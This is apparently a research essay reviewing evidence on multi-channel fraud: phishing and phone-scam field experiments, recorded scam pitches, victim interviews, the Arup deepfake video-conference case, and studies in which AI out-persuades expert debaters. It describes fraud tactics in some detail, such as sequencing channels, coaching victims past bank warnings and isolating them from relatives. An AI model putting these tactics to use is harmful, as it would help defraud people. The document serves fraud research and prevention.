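Trust carries over from one channel to another because the channels seem connected, whereas cues corroborate each other because they seem separate. A customer who follows Bayes' rule should end up equally confident whether the call or the app came first, because multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same result in any order. But if trust carries over, manipulation should work better when it starts with the trusted channel. Exposing one channel as fake should also reduce trust in the others more when the target thinks they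 are connected.

### More contacts, more chances

Several contacts may work better than one even without these mechanisms. Each extra contact is another chance to catch someone at a bad moment, and some people who never open an email will answer a phone. Suppose that each contact has a 5% chance of succeeding, regardless of the others. Three contacts will then catch 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of targets. A researcher who compared this with the 5% for a single contact could wrongly conclude that the channels reinforce one another.

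The same problem affects any experiment that finds a higher click rate after adding a phone call to an email. To separate the effect of corroboration from that of repeated contact, a researcher could contact every group three times. One group would get matching stories through three channels, another would get the same story three times through one channel, and a third would get unrelated stories through three channels. The first group should comply more often than either of the others if corroboration matters, but only about as often as the third if repeated contact explains everything.

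Another test is to compare people who ignored the first contact with people who receive only the second. If the contacts work separately, those who ignored the first should be no more likely to respond to the second, and will probably be less likely, since the people easiest to persuade have already responded. A higher response rate among them would be good evidence that the first message prepared them for the second, though the cause could be familiarity rather than corroboration.

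Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, proposes an eight-stage model of AI-enabled fraud in which the combination of channels is central. The stages run from researching the target to exploiting the victim further after the payment. In one stage, the attacker deliberately sequences the channels. In another, called "decision compression", the attacker reduces the time and the independent routes the target has for checking the request. Ashraf predicts that frauds that change channel at least twice will leave victims less time to decide than single-channel frauds.

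This is still a proposal, and Ashraf acknowledges that no controlled experiment has tested it. Ashraf applies the paper's coding scheme to a single case, a 2024 fraud in Hong Kong in which an employee made transfers after a video conference with faked colleagues. Even that case is hard to code. Ashraf records the decision time as "compressed" (defined in the paper as 5 to 30 minutes) but adds "same-day" (30 minutes to 24 hours).

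The prediction is also hard to reconcile with cryptocurrency investment fraud, which changes channel at least twice and can still take weeks. A collection of publicly reported frauds could show that multi-channel frauds move quickly. But it would consist mostly of large, successful frauds, and without failed attempts for comparison, it could not show that the extra channels made them succeed.

### When another channel hurts

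Each extra channel gives the fraudster another opportunity to make a mistake. If each channel has a 10% chance of containing a mistake that the target notices, three channels have a 27% chance of containing at least one. The messages also have to agree with one another, and the number of pairs that could conflict rises from three with three channels to ten with five.

A single contradiction between channels can lower a customer's confidence by more than the extra channels raised it. In the earlier example, the customer counted three cues as independent and reached a 75% probability that the contact was genuine. The caller now gives a different payment amount from the one on the web page. If such a mismatch is ten times as likely in a fraud as in a genuine contact, the odds that the contact is genuine fall from 3 to 1 to 0.3 to 1, or 23%. That is slightly below the 25% the customer would have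 reached from the text alone.

Real banks make mistakes too, so ten may be too high. If the mismatch is only twice as likely in a fraud, the customer still ends up at 60%. People who have dealt with a badly run call centre may excuse many mismatches. But truth-default theory suggests that a mismatch can weaken belief more than this calculation implies, because it may prompt a target who had been believing the story by default to re-examine all of it.

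An extra channel increases compliance overall only if few enough people notice a mismatch between the messages. Suppose that 10% of targets comply after a text alone and 13% after a text and a consistent call, while nobody who notices a mismatch complies. The call then reduces total compliance if more than about 23% of targets notice one. If the call's benefit is smaller, fewer noticed mismatches are enough to cancel it.

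A target who is frightened and still on the phone may not compare the amounts at all, so the pressure that stops people checking also keeps them from noticing the fraudster's inconsistencies. Contradictions are more likely when several people run the fraud. One person who reads the case number aloud from the web page will rarely contradict it, but a supposed police officer who takes over from a supposed bank employee has to know everything the first impostor said, because the target has heard both of them.

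## Field tests of phishing by email, phone and both

A field test could show whether a second channel convinces more people than it alerts to the fraud, because the targets don't know they are being tested. Calculation alone cannot show this. In these tests, researchers or security companies send a harmless imitation of a fraud to people at work or university and count how many comply. The more careful tests have mostly used one channel at a time, and the best-known figure for combined channels does not come from an experiment.

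### Ten versions of a phone scam

Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019), in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, tried ten versions of a phone scam on staff at Arizona State University. During one working week in March 2017, an automatic dialler rang 3,000 work phones, which the researchers divided at random into groups of 300. A recorded message described an urgent problem or a payment and asked the listener to press 1. A second message asked for the last four digits of the listener's Social Security number. The system recorded only whether the listener pressed a digit, then told them the call was part of a study.

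The researchers had reviewed more than 150 real scams and identified seven features that varied among them. Testing every combination would have required 384 groups, so they mostly varied one feature at a time. The standard call came from a Washington number and used a synthetic male voice with an American accent. The caller claimed to be from the IRS (the US tax authority) and threatened a lawsuit.

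In all, 148 people (4.9%) entered at least one digit. The researchers excluded 37 who said afterwards that the call had not convinced them, and counted the remaining 111 (3.7%) as "possibly tricked".

| Feature | Versions compared | Possibly tricked | Significant after correction for multiple tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claimed organisation | IRS or a university payroll office | 0.5% or 6.5% | Yes |
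| Area code | Washington or toll-free | 0.7% or 4.0% | Yes |
| Gender of voice | Male or female | 0.7% or 3.3% | No |
| Name on the phone's display | None or the payroll office | 7.0% or 10.3% | No |
| Type of voice | Synthetic or human | 0.7% or 2.0% | No |
| Accent | Indian or American | 1.0% or 2.0% | No |
| Motive | Reward or threat | 3.2% or 3.8% | No |

The claimed organisation made the clearest difference. The payroll calls also came from a local number and the IRS calls from a Washington one, but the organisation and its story probably explain most of the gap. When both calls came from a local number and made similar threats, the IRS call tricked only 2% and the payroll call tricked 7%. Staff also seem to have known about tax scams, since most of those who explained why they disbelieved the IRS calls said the agency would not ring them like this.

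The paper's abstract instead reports that a spoofed caller ID had a significant effect, but the paper's own tests do not support this. The call that displayed the payroll office's name tricked the most people, 31 of 300, but the same call without the name tricked 21, and chance could easily produce that gap. Comparing these two calls is also the closest the study comes to testing corroboration, since the voice and the display named the same office in one call, and only the voice named it in the other. Allowing for chance, the matching name could have slightly lowered the share of people tricked or raised it by as much as about eight percentage points.

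The result for toll-free numbers is less reliable than it looks in the table. Tu and colleagues tried three area codes and ran the significance test on the two that differed most, which makes a significant result more likely. If everyone who entered digits is counted, the comparison is 15 people to 6, which would not be significant after the same correction.

The other features may still make a difference, because an experiment of this size will miss moderate effects when a version tricks only two people in 300. It also cannot show how a synthetic voice would do today, since such voices sound far more natural than they did in 2017.

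A field experiment with phishing emails also suggests that relevance to the target matters more than standard persuasion techniques. *Testing the effectiveness of tailored phishing techniques* reports that, in tests on 747 employees of a university and a consultancy, these techniques had much less effect when the researchers closely tailored the emails to their targets.

### Live callers, office visits and emails

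University of Twente's *PhD Defence Jan-Willem Bullee* (2017) summarises Jan-Willem Bullée's doctoral thesis, which compared three ways of approaching employees. Strangers visited 162 people in their offices and asked for their keys, and 59% of those who had not been warned about such tricks handed them over. In an experiment with 92 participants, callers persuaded 40% of unwarned people to download and run software from an untrustworthy website. Another 593 people received an email asking for personal details. A generic version worked on 19% of them and a personalised one on 29%.

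The thesis found no effect of the target's age or sex. It also found no effect of using authority, which is another reason not to assume that Milgram's obedience rates apply directly to fraud.

People seem to underestimate how often they would comply. In an article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, Bullée describes a survey of Dutch academics in which none expected to install software after a cold call and 3% expected to give a stranger their office key. But describing the situation in a survey question makes the request sound suspicious, which may explain part of the gap between predicted and actual compliance.

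Bullée's 40% for phone calls is more than ten times the 3.7% in Arizona, mainly because the two studies counted different groups. Bullée approached only people who were there to answer the phone. In Arizona, Tu and colleagues counted every number they dialled, and the vast majority of their calls reached voicemail. Among the 256 people who pressed 1 to continue, 58% went on to enter digits. Bullée also used live callers, who could answer questions and deal with hesitation in a way the Arizona recording could not. An AI voice that can hold a conversation would be closer to his callers than to the recording.

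Familiarity with the caller probably raises compliance too. *A Framework for Predicting Phishing Websites using Neural Networks* (2011) reports a test in which coworkers rang 50 bank employees, chatted with them and then asked for their online banking details. Sixteen gave both username and password, and eight more gave only the username. As Tu and colleagues point out, the employees already knew the callers, so the test is better evidence about trust between coworkers than about how people respond to impostors.

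Bullée's phone attack used more than one channel, because the caller directed people to a link in a chat window, and the link led to a website. But everyone in the experiment faced the same combination, so the results don't show how many would have installed the software after a message with the same link and no call.

### How long a warning lasts

Some people in the phone and office experiments had received information beforehand about how to recognise such scams, and it helped considerably. Only 17% of them installed the software, compared with 40% of the others, but 37% still gave a stranger their keys, compared with 59%.

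The protection a warning gives may not last long. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2016) phoned 48 university staff, some of whom had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder with a printed reminder one or two weeks before. Of the 26 people who had not been warned, 12 complied (46%). Among those who had, 1 of 11 complied a week after the warning (9%) and 6 of 11 complied after two weeks (55%).

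The groups were so small that one more person complying would have doubled the 9%. The researchers also gave the leaflet to whole departments, so differences between departments could have affected the result. They moved anyone who could not remember the material into the unwarned group, which partly undid the random assignment. This also makes the result harder to explain, because the people who complied after two weeks all remembered receiving the leaflet. Perhaps remembering a warning is not enough for someone to apply it during a call, or perhaps the 55% is largely chance. Eleven people are too few to determine how often an employer should repeat a warning.

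### IBM's tripled click rate

The figure people usually quote for combined channels comes from IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2022* (2022). IBM's targeted phishing campaigns had an average click rate of 17.8%, or 53.2% when they added phone calls. IBM presented this result under the heading "Vishing Triples Phishing Click Rate" in its press release, *Manufacturing Felt Brunt of Cyberattacks in 2021 as Supply Chain Woes Grew* (2022).

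X-Force Red, an IBM team that tests its clients by staging attacks on them, ran the campaigns as simulations in 2020 and 2021. Infosecurity Magazine (2022) wrongly attributed the increase to calls by real attackers ("threat actors"). IBM does not give the number of campaigns or targets behind either percentage, or describe any random assignment.

Campaigns were not randomly assigned to include calls, so those with calls may have differed from the others in many other ways. For example, a client that pays for phone calls may also get a more carefully researched email. The content of a message alone can make a difference of this size. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 7,225 undergraduates received one of eight kinds of phishing email. Of those who received a threat to their course registration, 37.3% clicked, compared with an average of 13.3% across all versions.

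Even if the calls caused the entire increase, they could have done so by giving the attackers a second, independent chance to fool each target, without making the emails more believable. After the email alone, 82.2% of targets had not clicked. To reach 53.2% overall, the callers had to persuade about 43% of those people. Bullée's callers persuaded 40% of unwarned people with no email beforehand, and using that rate instead gives a combined 51%, close to IBM's 53.2%. The comparison is rough because running a program, as Bullée's callers asked, is a bigger step than clicking a link, and the targets were different people.

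If IBM calculated the 53.2% only from people who picked up the phone, the rate for everyone it tried to reach would be lower. The Arizona calls suggest the difference could be large.

The targets' own remarks are better evidence for corroboration. Stephanie Carruthers, a social engineering expert on the X-Force Red team, told Security Intelligence, an IBM publication, that people had found her email suspicious but then thanked her for calling. Truth-default theory would predict this reaction. But a few remembered remarks cannot show how common it was, or how many people became more suspicious when she called.

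### Verizon's comparison of phone and email

The telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), using data from almost a hundred contributors. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) found that the median click rate in phishing simulations was 40% higher for phone-based methods, such as calls and texts, than for email. Ucar (2026), in *2026 Verizon DBIR*, quotes the medians from the full report as about 2% for phone-based methods and 1.4% for email, a difference of about 0.6 percentage points.

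Both rates are far below IBM's 17.8%, which came from emails that specialists aimed at particular targets. Readers can infer little about employees in general from a click rate unless they know how much work went into the message.

Ucar runs Keepnet, which sells phishing simulations and supplied some of Verizon's phone data. He concludes that the typical employee is roughly 40% more likely to fall for a phone call than an email, "all else equal". But the medians describe campaigns, not employees, and nobody controlled for other differences between the phone and email campaigns. The phone figure comes from only 35 campaigns, which Verizon acknowledges is a small sample. According to PhishingBox, another vendor, the phone category includes texts, calls and emails that ask the reader to ring a number. Those emails already combine two channels, email and phone.

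A small laboratory study found the opposite order. Omer and Pöhn (2026), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques*, presented 12 people in Munich with the same five fraudulent stories as emails, texts, voice messages and pop-up windows. Participants said they would respond to 53% of the personalised emails and 48% of the generic ones, but only 7% of the voice messages. These answers are weak evidence about behaviour because the sample was small and participants only said what they would do. Their reasons are more useful, because several objected that the caller should have sent an email instead. Whether a call works better than an email may depend mostly on whether people expect to be contacted by phone about that kind of business.

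Even a perfect comparison of phone and email would not show what happens when a fraudster uses both. Take Verizon's medians at face value, so that 1.4% of people fall for an email and 2% for a call:

- If the two work independently, about 3.4% will fall for at least one of them.
- If everyone who falls for the email would have fallen for the call anyway, the total stays at 2%.
- If the call makes the email more believable, the total could be well above 3.4%.
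- If getting both makes people suspicious, it could be below 2%.

Keepnet describes combined attacks in its announcement, *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). It says that in its simulations the email usually arrives first to set the context, followed by a text and often a call as "the final push". It gives no success rate for the sequence and does not compare it with the email or the call alone.

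### The missing experiment

A short search found no randomised trial comparing one channel with a combination of channels, though it could have missed one. Such a gap would fit with a review of social engineering research, cited by Omer and Pöhn, which concluded that experiments had neglected attacks outside email and websites. Email studies can be very large. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* describes one that used data on nine simulated emails sent to about 62,000 employees.

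The trial would need to randomly assign employees of the same organisation to at least four groups. Every group would get the same story and final request, such as entering a password on a harmless test page. The researchers would count everyone assigned to a group, including people who never answered the phone. The percentages below are invented to show how the results could differ.

| What each person receives | Compliance if only the number of contacts matters | Compliance if corroboration also matters |
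| --- | --- | --- |
| One email | 10% | 10% |
| Two emails | 19% | 19% |
| One call | 15% | 15% |
| An email and a call that refers to it | 24% | 35% |

If the email and the call work independently, about 24% of people would comply, because 10% comply with the email and 15% of the remaining 90% comply with the call. A result of 35% would mean that the combination achieves more than the separate effects can explain. IBM compared the combination with the email alone, which could not distinguish between these two cases.

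The group that receives two emails tests whether the effects of separate contacts are independent. If they are, two emails should fool 19% of people. If they fool only 13%, people who resisted the first email were less likely to fall for the second, and 24% is probably too high a benchmark for the email and call as well. Even a combined result of 24% might then be a sign of corroboration.

That correction is imperfect because some people ignore every email but always answer the phone, so a call could succeed with them where another email would not. To address this, a fifth group would receive the email and a call that makes the same request but tells an unrelated story.

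To distinguish 24% from 35% with reasonable confidence, the trial would need about 270 people in each of the two groups that get both an email and a call. Tu and colleagues' groups were slightly larger. If click rates were as low as Verizon's, the trial would need many more people, for example about 2,500 per group to distinguish 3.4% from 5%.

The researchers should also count how many people in each group report the attack. A call that fools a few more employees but makes many others alert the security team could leave a real fraudster worse off. In Arizona, the journalism school noticed the calls within three hours and soon emailed a warning to all its staff. Testing every group at the same time would help stop such warnings from affecting some groups more than others.

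Complaints are a more serious obstacle. The university's ethics board paused the Arizona study for about 12 hours because of complaints about the calls, then allowed it to continue. A trial that contacts people twice would probably annoy more people. But security companies already run phishing tests by email and phone for clients who have agreed to them, and they could turn a test into an experiment by choosing at random which employees to phone.

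## Recorded fraud pitches and victims' accounts

Recordings of fraud calls and interviews with victims show the real fear and long deceptions that experiments leave out. But they have no control groups, and most concern frauds that succeeded.

### What fraudsters said on 128 tapes

Some of the best recordings come from American investigators who posed as victims. When one of 12 law enforcement agencies found an elderly victim who was getting many calls from fraudsters, it had the calls forwarded to its office, where investigators answered as the victim and recorded the conversation. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, gave 650 of these tapes to a team led by the social psychologist Anthony Pratkanis. For the NASD Investor Education Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006), the team coded 128 full transcripts covering seven kinds of scam, including fake investments, lotteries, rare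 coins and offers to recover earlier losses.

The researchers counted 1,103 uses of 13 tactics, an average of 8.6 per transcript.

| Tactic | What the caller does | Uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phantom fixation | Holds out the prospect of riches | 248 |
| Scarcity | Makes the offer seem rare | 168 |
| Source credibility | Claims to represent a known, legitimate business | 121 |
| Comparison | Sets the price beside a higher one | 102 |
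| Friendship | Acts like the target's friend | 99 |
| Commitment | Holds the target to something they agreed to earlier | 63 |
| Social consensus | Makes it seem that everyone is buying | 59 |
| Reciprocity | Does a small favour first | 56 |
| Landscaping | Arranges the conversation so that every choice leads to the payment | 53 |
| Profiling | Asks questions to find out what moves the target | 52 |
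| Fear | Frightens or intimidates the target | 42 |
| Authority | Plays an authority figure | 25 |
| Dependence | Plays a helpless young person who needs the target | 15 |

Promises of wealth appear 248 times in 128 transcripts, so the coders must have counted repeated uses of the same tactic. The average of nearly nine tactics per pitch therefore includes repeats. Investment pitches had the most uses of any scam type but the least variety of tactics.

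The ranking also depends on which scams the tapes covered, and most were sales pitches. Authority and fear together make up only 6% of the uses, yet a call from a fake bank fraud team relies on both. A count based on recent bank impostor calls would probably produce a very different ranking.

The counts also don't show which tactics work. An investigator answered every call, so nobody knows which pitches would have persuaded the real target. Investigators may also have stayed on the line longer than an ordinary person would, and so heard more tactics. The study notes that home shopping programmes use most of the same methods, such as a friendly host, a countdown clock and calls from satisfied buyers.

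The counts may still deserve some weight, because fraudsters earn money only when somebody pays and so have a reason to drop pitches that fail. But fraudsters can also copy one another's habits, and a promise of riches may be common only because it is easy to make.

According to the study, combining many tactics puts victims in a kind of haze in which they stop noticing that someone is persuading them. The evidence is a fraudster's description of the effect and victims' remarks that they didn't know what they had been thinking. The transcripts don't include outcomes, so they cannot show whether a pitch with nine tactics works better than one with three.

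The tapes are better evidence of how fraudsters adapt to the target. Investment callers often rang several times, spent much of the conversation asking about the target's personal life, and used the answers in later calls. One fraudster told the researchers that he began each call to a deeply religious woman by praying with her for 15 minutes. Lottery callers did less of this and talked mainly about the prize. The researchers attribute this difference to lottery fraudsters choosing people who are already inclined to respond. The Arizona phone experiment also suggested that how well a story fits its target matters.

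### How victims differ from other people

The same team surveyed 165 people with verified fraud losses of at least $1,000 and 150 randomly selected non-victims over 45.

| | Investment fraud victims | Lottery fraud victims | Non-victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial questions answered correctly | 58% | 32% | 41% |
| College degree | 69% | 24% | 37% |
| Living alone | 28% | 57% | 41% |
| Income below $30,000 | 26% | 62% | 44% |

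The researchers had expected victims of investment fraud to know less about finance than other people, but the victims knew more. They concluded that financial education alone will not prevent fraud. Exposure may explain part of the difference, since people with money to invest learn about investing and also attract sellers of fake investments. When the researchers compared the victims with 73 non-victims who were probably active investors, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 9 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even so, they found no sign that knowing about bonds and mutual funds protected anyone.

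Both groups of victims reported more misfortunes than non-victims, but the fraud may have caused some of them. For example, 76% of lottery victims said their finances had got worse, compared with 23% of non-victims. Lottery victims were also more likely to have lost a spouse or partner (35%, compared with 9% of non-victims), which fraud cannot explain, although the victims' greater age might.

About 78% of the non-victims the team approached refused the survey, compared with 50% of investment fraud victims and 59% of lottery fraud victims. The study treats this as a sign that victims are more willing to listen to strangers. Refusal rates at least measure behaviour rather than opinion, but the victims came from the lists of a call centre that works with fraud victims, and some may have agreed because they cared about the subject.

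The team also asked the verified victims whether anyone had defrauded them. Only 20% to 60% said yes, depending on the wording of the question. A survey that relies on people's own answers will therefore count many victims as non-victims, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

### Personality and susceptibility

In *Scam Compliance and the Psychology of Persuasion*, Modic and Lea tried to measure susceptibility to scams directly. They wrote 30 statements based on research into persuasion and kept 12, which formed four scales: authority, social influence, need for consistency and lack of self-control. They asked 284 students at the University of Exeter about 14 kinds of scam. Of these students, 30% had given personal information to at least one scam, and 33% had lost money.

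Each extra point on the seven-point consistency scale was associated with 26% higher odds of having given information. Each extra point on the self-control scale, where high scores mean poor control, was associated with 54% higher odds of having lost money. The authority scale predicted neither outcome. In a second study, which recruited more widely online, all four scales were related to compliance over the previous three years.

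The scales' names can be misleading. Low-balling exploits people's wish to honour a commitment, but the three "consistency" statements cover whether people are organised, keep to a schedule and arrive on time. The authority statements measure trust in authorities rather than obedience to them, so they don't test whether Milgram's findings apply to fraud. The students had lost money mostly to free-gift offers and online auctions, and no more than 1% had lost any to phishing, a romance scam or a high-pressure investment call.

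*The Cyberpsychology of Deception* (Lacey, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 18 studies of actual victims published between 2013 and 2023. Impulsivity was the most consistent risk factor and predicted victimisation in four of the five large surveys. But two of those four, both by the psychologist Monica Whitty, have the same numbers of victims (1,057) and non-victims (10,723), so they almost certainly used the same people and should not be counted as separate confirmations.

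Trust came up most often in interviews, where victims used it to explain why they had believed the scammer, so it is partly a description of what happened rather than a pre-existing trait. A Canadian study of people aged 60 to 90 linked victimisation to lower mental ability, while a much larger American study of people over 50 linked it to higher mental ability.

Half of the 18 studies either combined different scams or did not say which scam they covered. Combining scams can hide large differences between victims. In the 2006 survey, investment fraud victims scored well above non-victims on the financial questions and lottery fraud victims scored well below them, but all the victims together would average about 43%, almost the same as the non-victims' 41%. None of the studies covered cryptocurrency fraud in which the scammer displays fake returns.

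On this evidence, personality tests can't reliably identify future victims. Impulsive people are probably at somewhat higher risk, and different people fall for different frauds.

### Checks that failed

Victims' accounts of particular frauds show that many were suspicious and tried to check, which the surveys miss. For *The Psychology of Scams*, researchers working for the British consumer organisation Which? interviewed 20 victims in July and August 2022. All had lost at least £500 by bank transfer, five each to impersonation, investment, purchase and romance scams. Which? changed names where necessary.

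| Victim and fraud | Check | Apparent result | Why it proved little |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth, bank impostor, £9,000 | Asked the caller how she could know he was genuine | He listed her recent transactions | It showed only that he had information about her account |
| Aliyah, bank impostor, £1,000 | Compared the caller's number with the one on her branch's website | The numbers matched | A caller can fake the number that a phone displays |
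| Mark, online seller, £550 | Looked into reviewers' profiles and found the business address on a map | The reviewers seemed real and the building existed | Neither showed that this seller had any goods |
| Kevin, romance scam, £550 | Tested her on obscure bands and checked that her number was from Chicago | She knew the bands and the area code was right | Neither established who she was |
| Lyla, investment offer from her sister's hacked number, £3,000 | Looked at the website and at screenshots of her sister's profits | Both looked genuine | The fraudster had sent them |

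These people mostly checked things that the fraudster had supplied, could look up or could fake. Aliyah came closest to an independent check, because she found the branch's number on its real website. But she only compared it with the number on her screen, as the caller had suggested, so her caution ended up supporting his story. Ringing the branch herself would probably have ended the fraud.

Lyla, Ruth and Katie had all paid before contact with someone the fraudster did not control exposed the fraud. Lyla saw her sister in person. Ruth went to her branch for an appointment that the caller had invented. Katie, who had sent £4,000 to a man she met online, learned the truth after her brother messaged him and the man blocked her.

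Fraudsters often kept away people who might have raised doubts. Aliyah's caller had her ask her sister to leave the room, and a fake investment adviser told Remi that the offer was open to only ten people. Francesca hid her online relationship without being told to, because she expected her family to judge her. These accounts fit Asch's results on dissenters, but they don't show how often a relative's doubts prevent a loss, because someone whose brother had stepped in before the first payment would not have qualified for the interviews.

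Oliver's case involved two channels, email and phone. He skimmed an email that seemed to come from the tax authority, and several days later a caller threatened him with prison over the same supposed debt. He was rushing to a meeting and paid £600, partly to get the caller off the phone. The email may have made the call more believable, or he may have complied without giving the story much thought.

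### Coached past the bank's warnings

Banks display warnings before suspicious payments, but by then the victim may trust the caller more than the warning. Ruth's caller told her in advance which screens would appear, including the fraud warning, and how to respond to each. His correct predictions made him seem to be working from inside the bank, although any customer of the same bank could have made them.

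Aliyah's caller went further and promised to remove the warning before her next payment. The bank did not repeat the warning for someone she had already paid, so when it did not appear, she concluded that he controlled her account. In both cases the fraudster used a safeguard to make himself more convincing.

A warning from a person also failed to stop Susan, who thought she was helping her daughter. She recalled a bank cashier asking whether the request was genuine, but she felt sure it was. She was also caring for her father, who had recently left hospital, and had not wanted to look into the message when it arrived.

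Which? argues from cases like hers that stress makes people easier to defraud. That is plausible and consistent with the life events in the 2006 survey, but 20 victims with no comparison group cannot establish it, since many people who ignore scam messages are also stressed. Which? was campaigning at the time for banks to reimburse victims, and some of its interviewees had sought refunds, so both had reasons to emphasise how careful the victims had been.

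### The Arup fraud, step by step

In January 2024, a finance employee at the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to fraudsters. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, gives the official account without naming the firm. An email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer at the UK head office invited the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions. After the conference, the fraudsters sent him payment instructions by instant message.

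The employee first took the email for phishing, according to SC Media, which cites CNN, but the familiar faces on the video call convinced him. Police told Kong, in *Everyone looked real*, that everyone else on the call was fake. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* reports that there were four to six supposed colleagues and that the "CFO" ended the meeting in a hurry. The employee then made 15 transfers to five accounts over a week, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*.

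In the table, the third column is an inference from what the employee did.

| Step | What the employee saw | What it seemed to confirm | Independent check that would have exposed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email | The CFO asking for a secret transaction | A senior executive needed his help | Ringing the CFO on a number from the company directory |
| Video conference | The CFO and several colleagues, with the right faces and voices | The email was genuine, and other staff knew about the deal | Contacting any one of those colleagues separately |
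| Instant messages | Further payment instructions | The sender was the CFO he had just seen | Ringing the CFO back through the company's own phone system |
| Transfers | Payments going through to five local accounts | The deal was proceeding normally | Asking the head office to confirm the accounts before paying |

He eventually discovered the fraud by checking with the UK head office (Prakash, 2024, *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*). The same check would have exposed it before the first transfer, but the supposed need for secrecy gave him a reason not to make it.

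Police believed that the fraudsters had recorded the conference in advance, using public video clips and audio, and that nobody on it interacted with the victim. If so, a simple question during the call might have exposed the fraud. Police now advise people to ask a caller to turn their head or to test them with questions. These checks will become less useful as live imitations improve, but ringing a colleague on a known number works however good the fake is. In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said he had made a live fake of himself in about 45 minutes with open-source software, though it wasn't very convincing.

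The sequence fits truth-default theory well, because a second channel reassured someone who had begun to doubt the first. It is less clear that the agreement between channels persuaded him. In early 2024, few people knew that anyone could fake a whole meeting, so a video call with several familiar colleagues would have seemed like very strong evidence by itself and might have worked just as well without the email. The CFO's authority and the presence of several apparently willing colleagues could also have contributed, and one case is not enough to separate these explanations.

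The employee's initial suspicion, which is central to using this case as evidence of corroboration, is also known only from what he said afterwards, when he had to explain how he had lost US$25.6 million of his employer's money. His account may be entirely accurate, but he had a strong reason to remember being cautious and to remember the call as very convincing.

Hong Kong police began counting deepfake frauds separately in 2023 and had received only three cases by the end of May 2024. In one of the others, which followed nearly the same pattern, a WhatsApp message from a fake CFO and a video conference of almost 30 minutes led to a loss of nearly HK$4 million. Larger cases have followed elsewhere. US prosecutors have charged three people with using AI to impersonate executives and attorneys and steal about $129 million, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate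 CEOs and attorneys* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations.

In the Arup case, AI was a tool in the sense used earlier. It produced the faces and voices, but nothing in the official account suggests that it chose the target or decided what to do next.

### The frauds that nobody records

Police files, news reports and victim interviews contain few failed attempts. Suppose that fraudsters make 10,000 attempts, of which 100 succeed, and that 90 of those 100 used a second channel. This sounds like strong evidence for second channels, but it depends entirely on the 9,900 failures:

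- If 4,500 of the failures also used a second channel, the success rate was 2.0% with one and 0.2% without, so the second channel may have helped a great deal.
- If 9,405 of them did, the success rate was 0.9% with a second channel and 2.0% without, so it may have done harm.

A researcher who saw only the 100 successes could not tell these two situations apart.

Hindsight can also distort victims' accounts. Once people know they were deceived, they may remember doubts they barely noticed at the time, or forget doubts that now embarrass them. Seventeen of the 20 people Which? interviewed had lost their money within the previous 18 months, which is still long enough for their memories to change. Lacey and colleagues recommend interviewing victims sooner for this reason.

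Fraudsters' own documents don't depend on victims' memories. Asyalı et al. (2026) point out in *Fake it till you make it* that earlier research on romance-baiting relied mainly on secondary sources, such as victims' stories and court papers, and that scammers' instruction manuals could give a more direct view. But a manual shows what its writer thinks will work and, like the tapes, doesn't show how often people pay.

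A more informative study would compare victims with people who received the same approach but stopped before paying. Banks and employers could find some of the people who stopped through blocked payments and reported attempts. Researchers could interview both groups within days, ask whom each person had contacted, and estimate how much an independent check reduces the chance of a loss. They would have to account for the possibility that people who make such checks were more suspicious to begin with.

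## Experiments in which AI persuades people

In the Arup fraud, AI produced the faces and voices, but people seem to have planned what the fakes would say. Researchers have also tested AI systems that do the persuading themselves. In the strongest of these experiments, AI changed people's opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did.

### Debaters, canvassers and AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants answered three questions about a British policy proposal, each on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after chatting with an AI system or a human who argued for the proposal. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured the effect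 by comparing participants' final scores with those of a control group who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 of the best performers among 1,154 people in a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
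| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters after extra training | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The experts had good reason to try hard because they were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. In the coaching sessions, debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could be chance.

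The canvassers moved people by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 5.9 points more, nearly twice the canvassers' effect. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. This decline matters a great deal for politics, but much less for a fraud that ends when the victim pays.

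### Speed and quantity

The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In the second experiment, the researchers held one group of AI persuaders to roughly the debaters' length and pace, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points.

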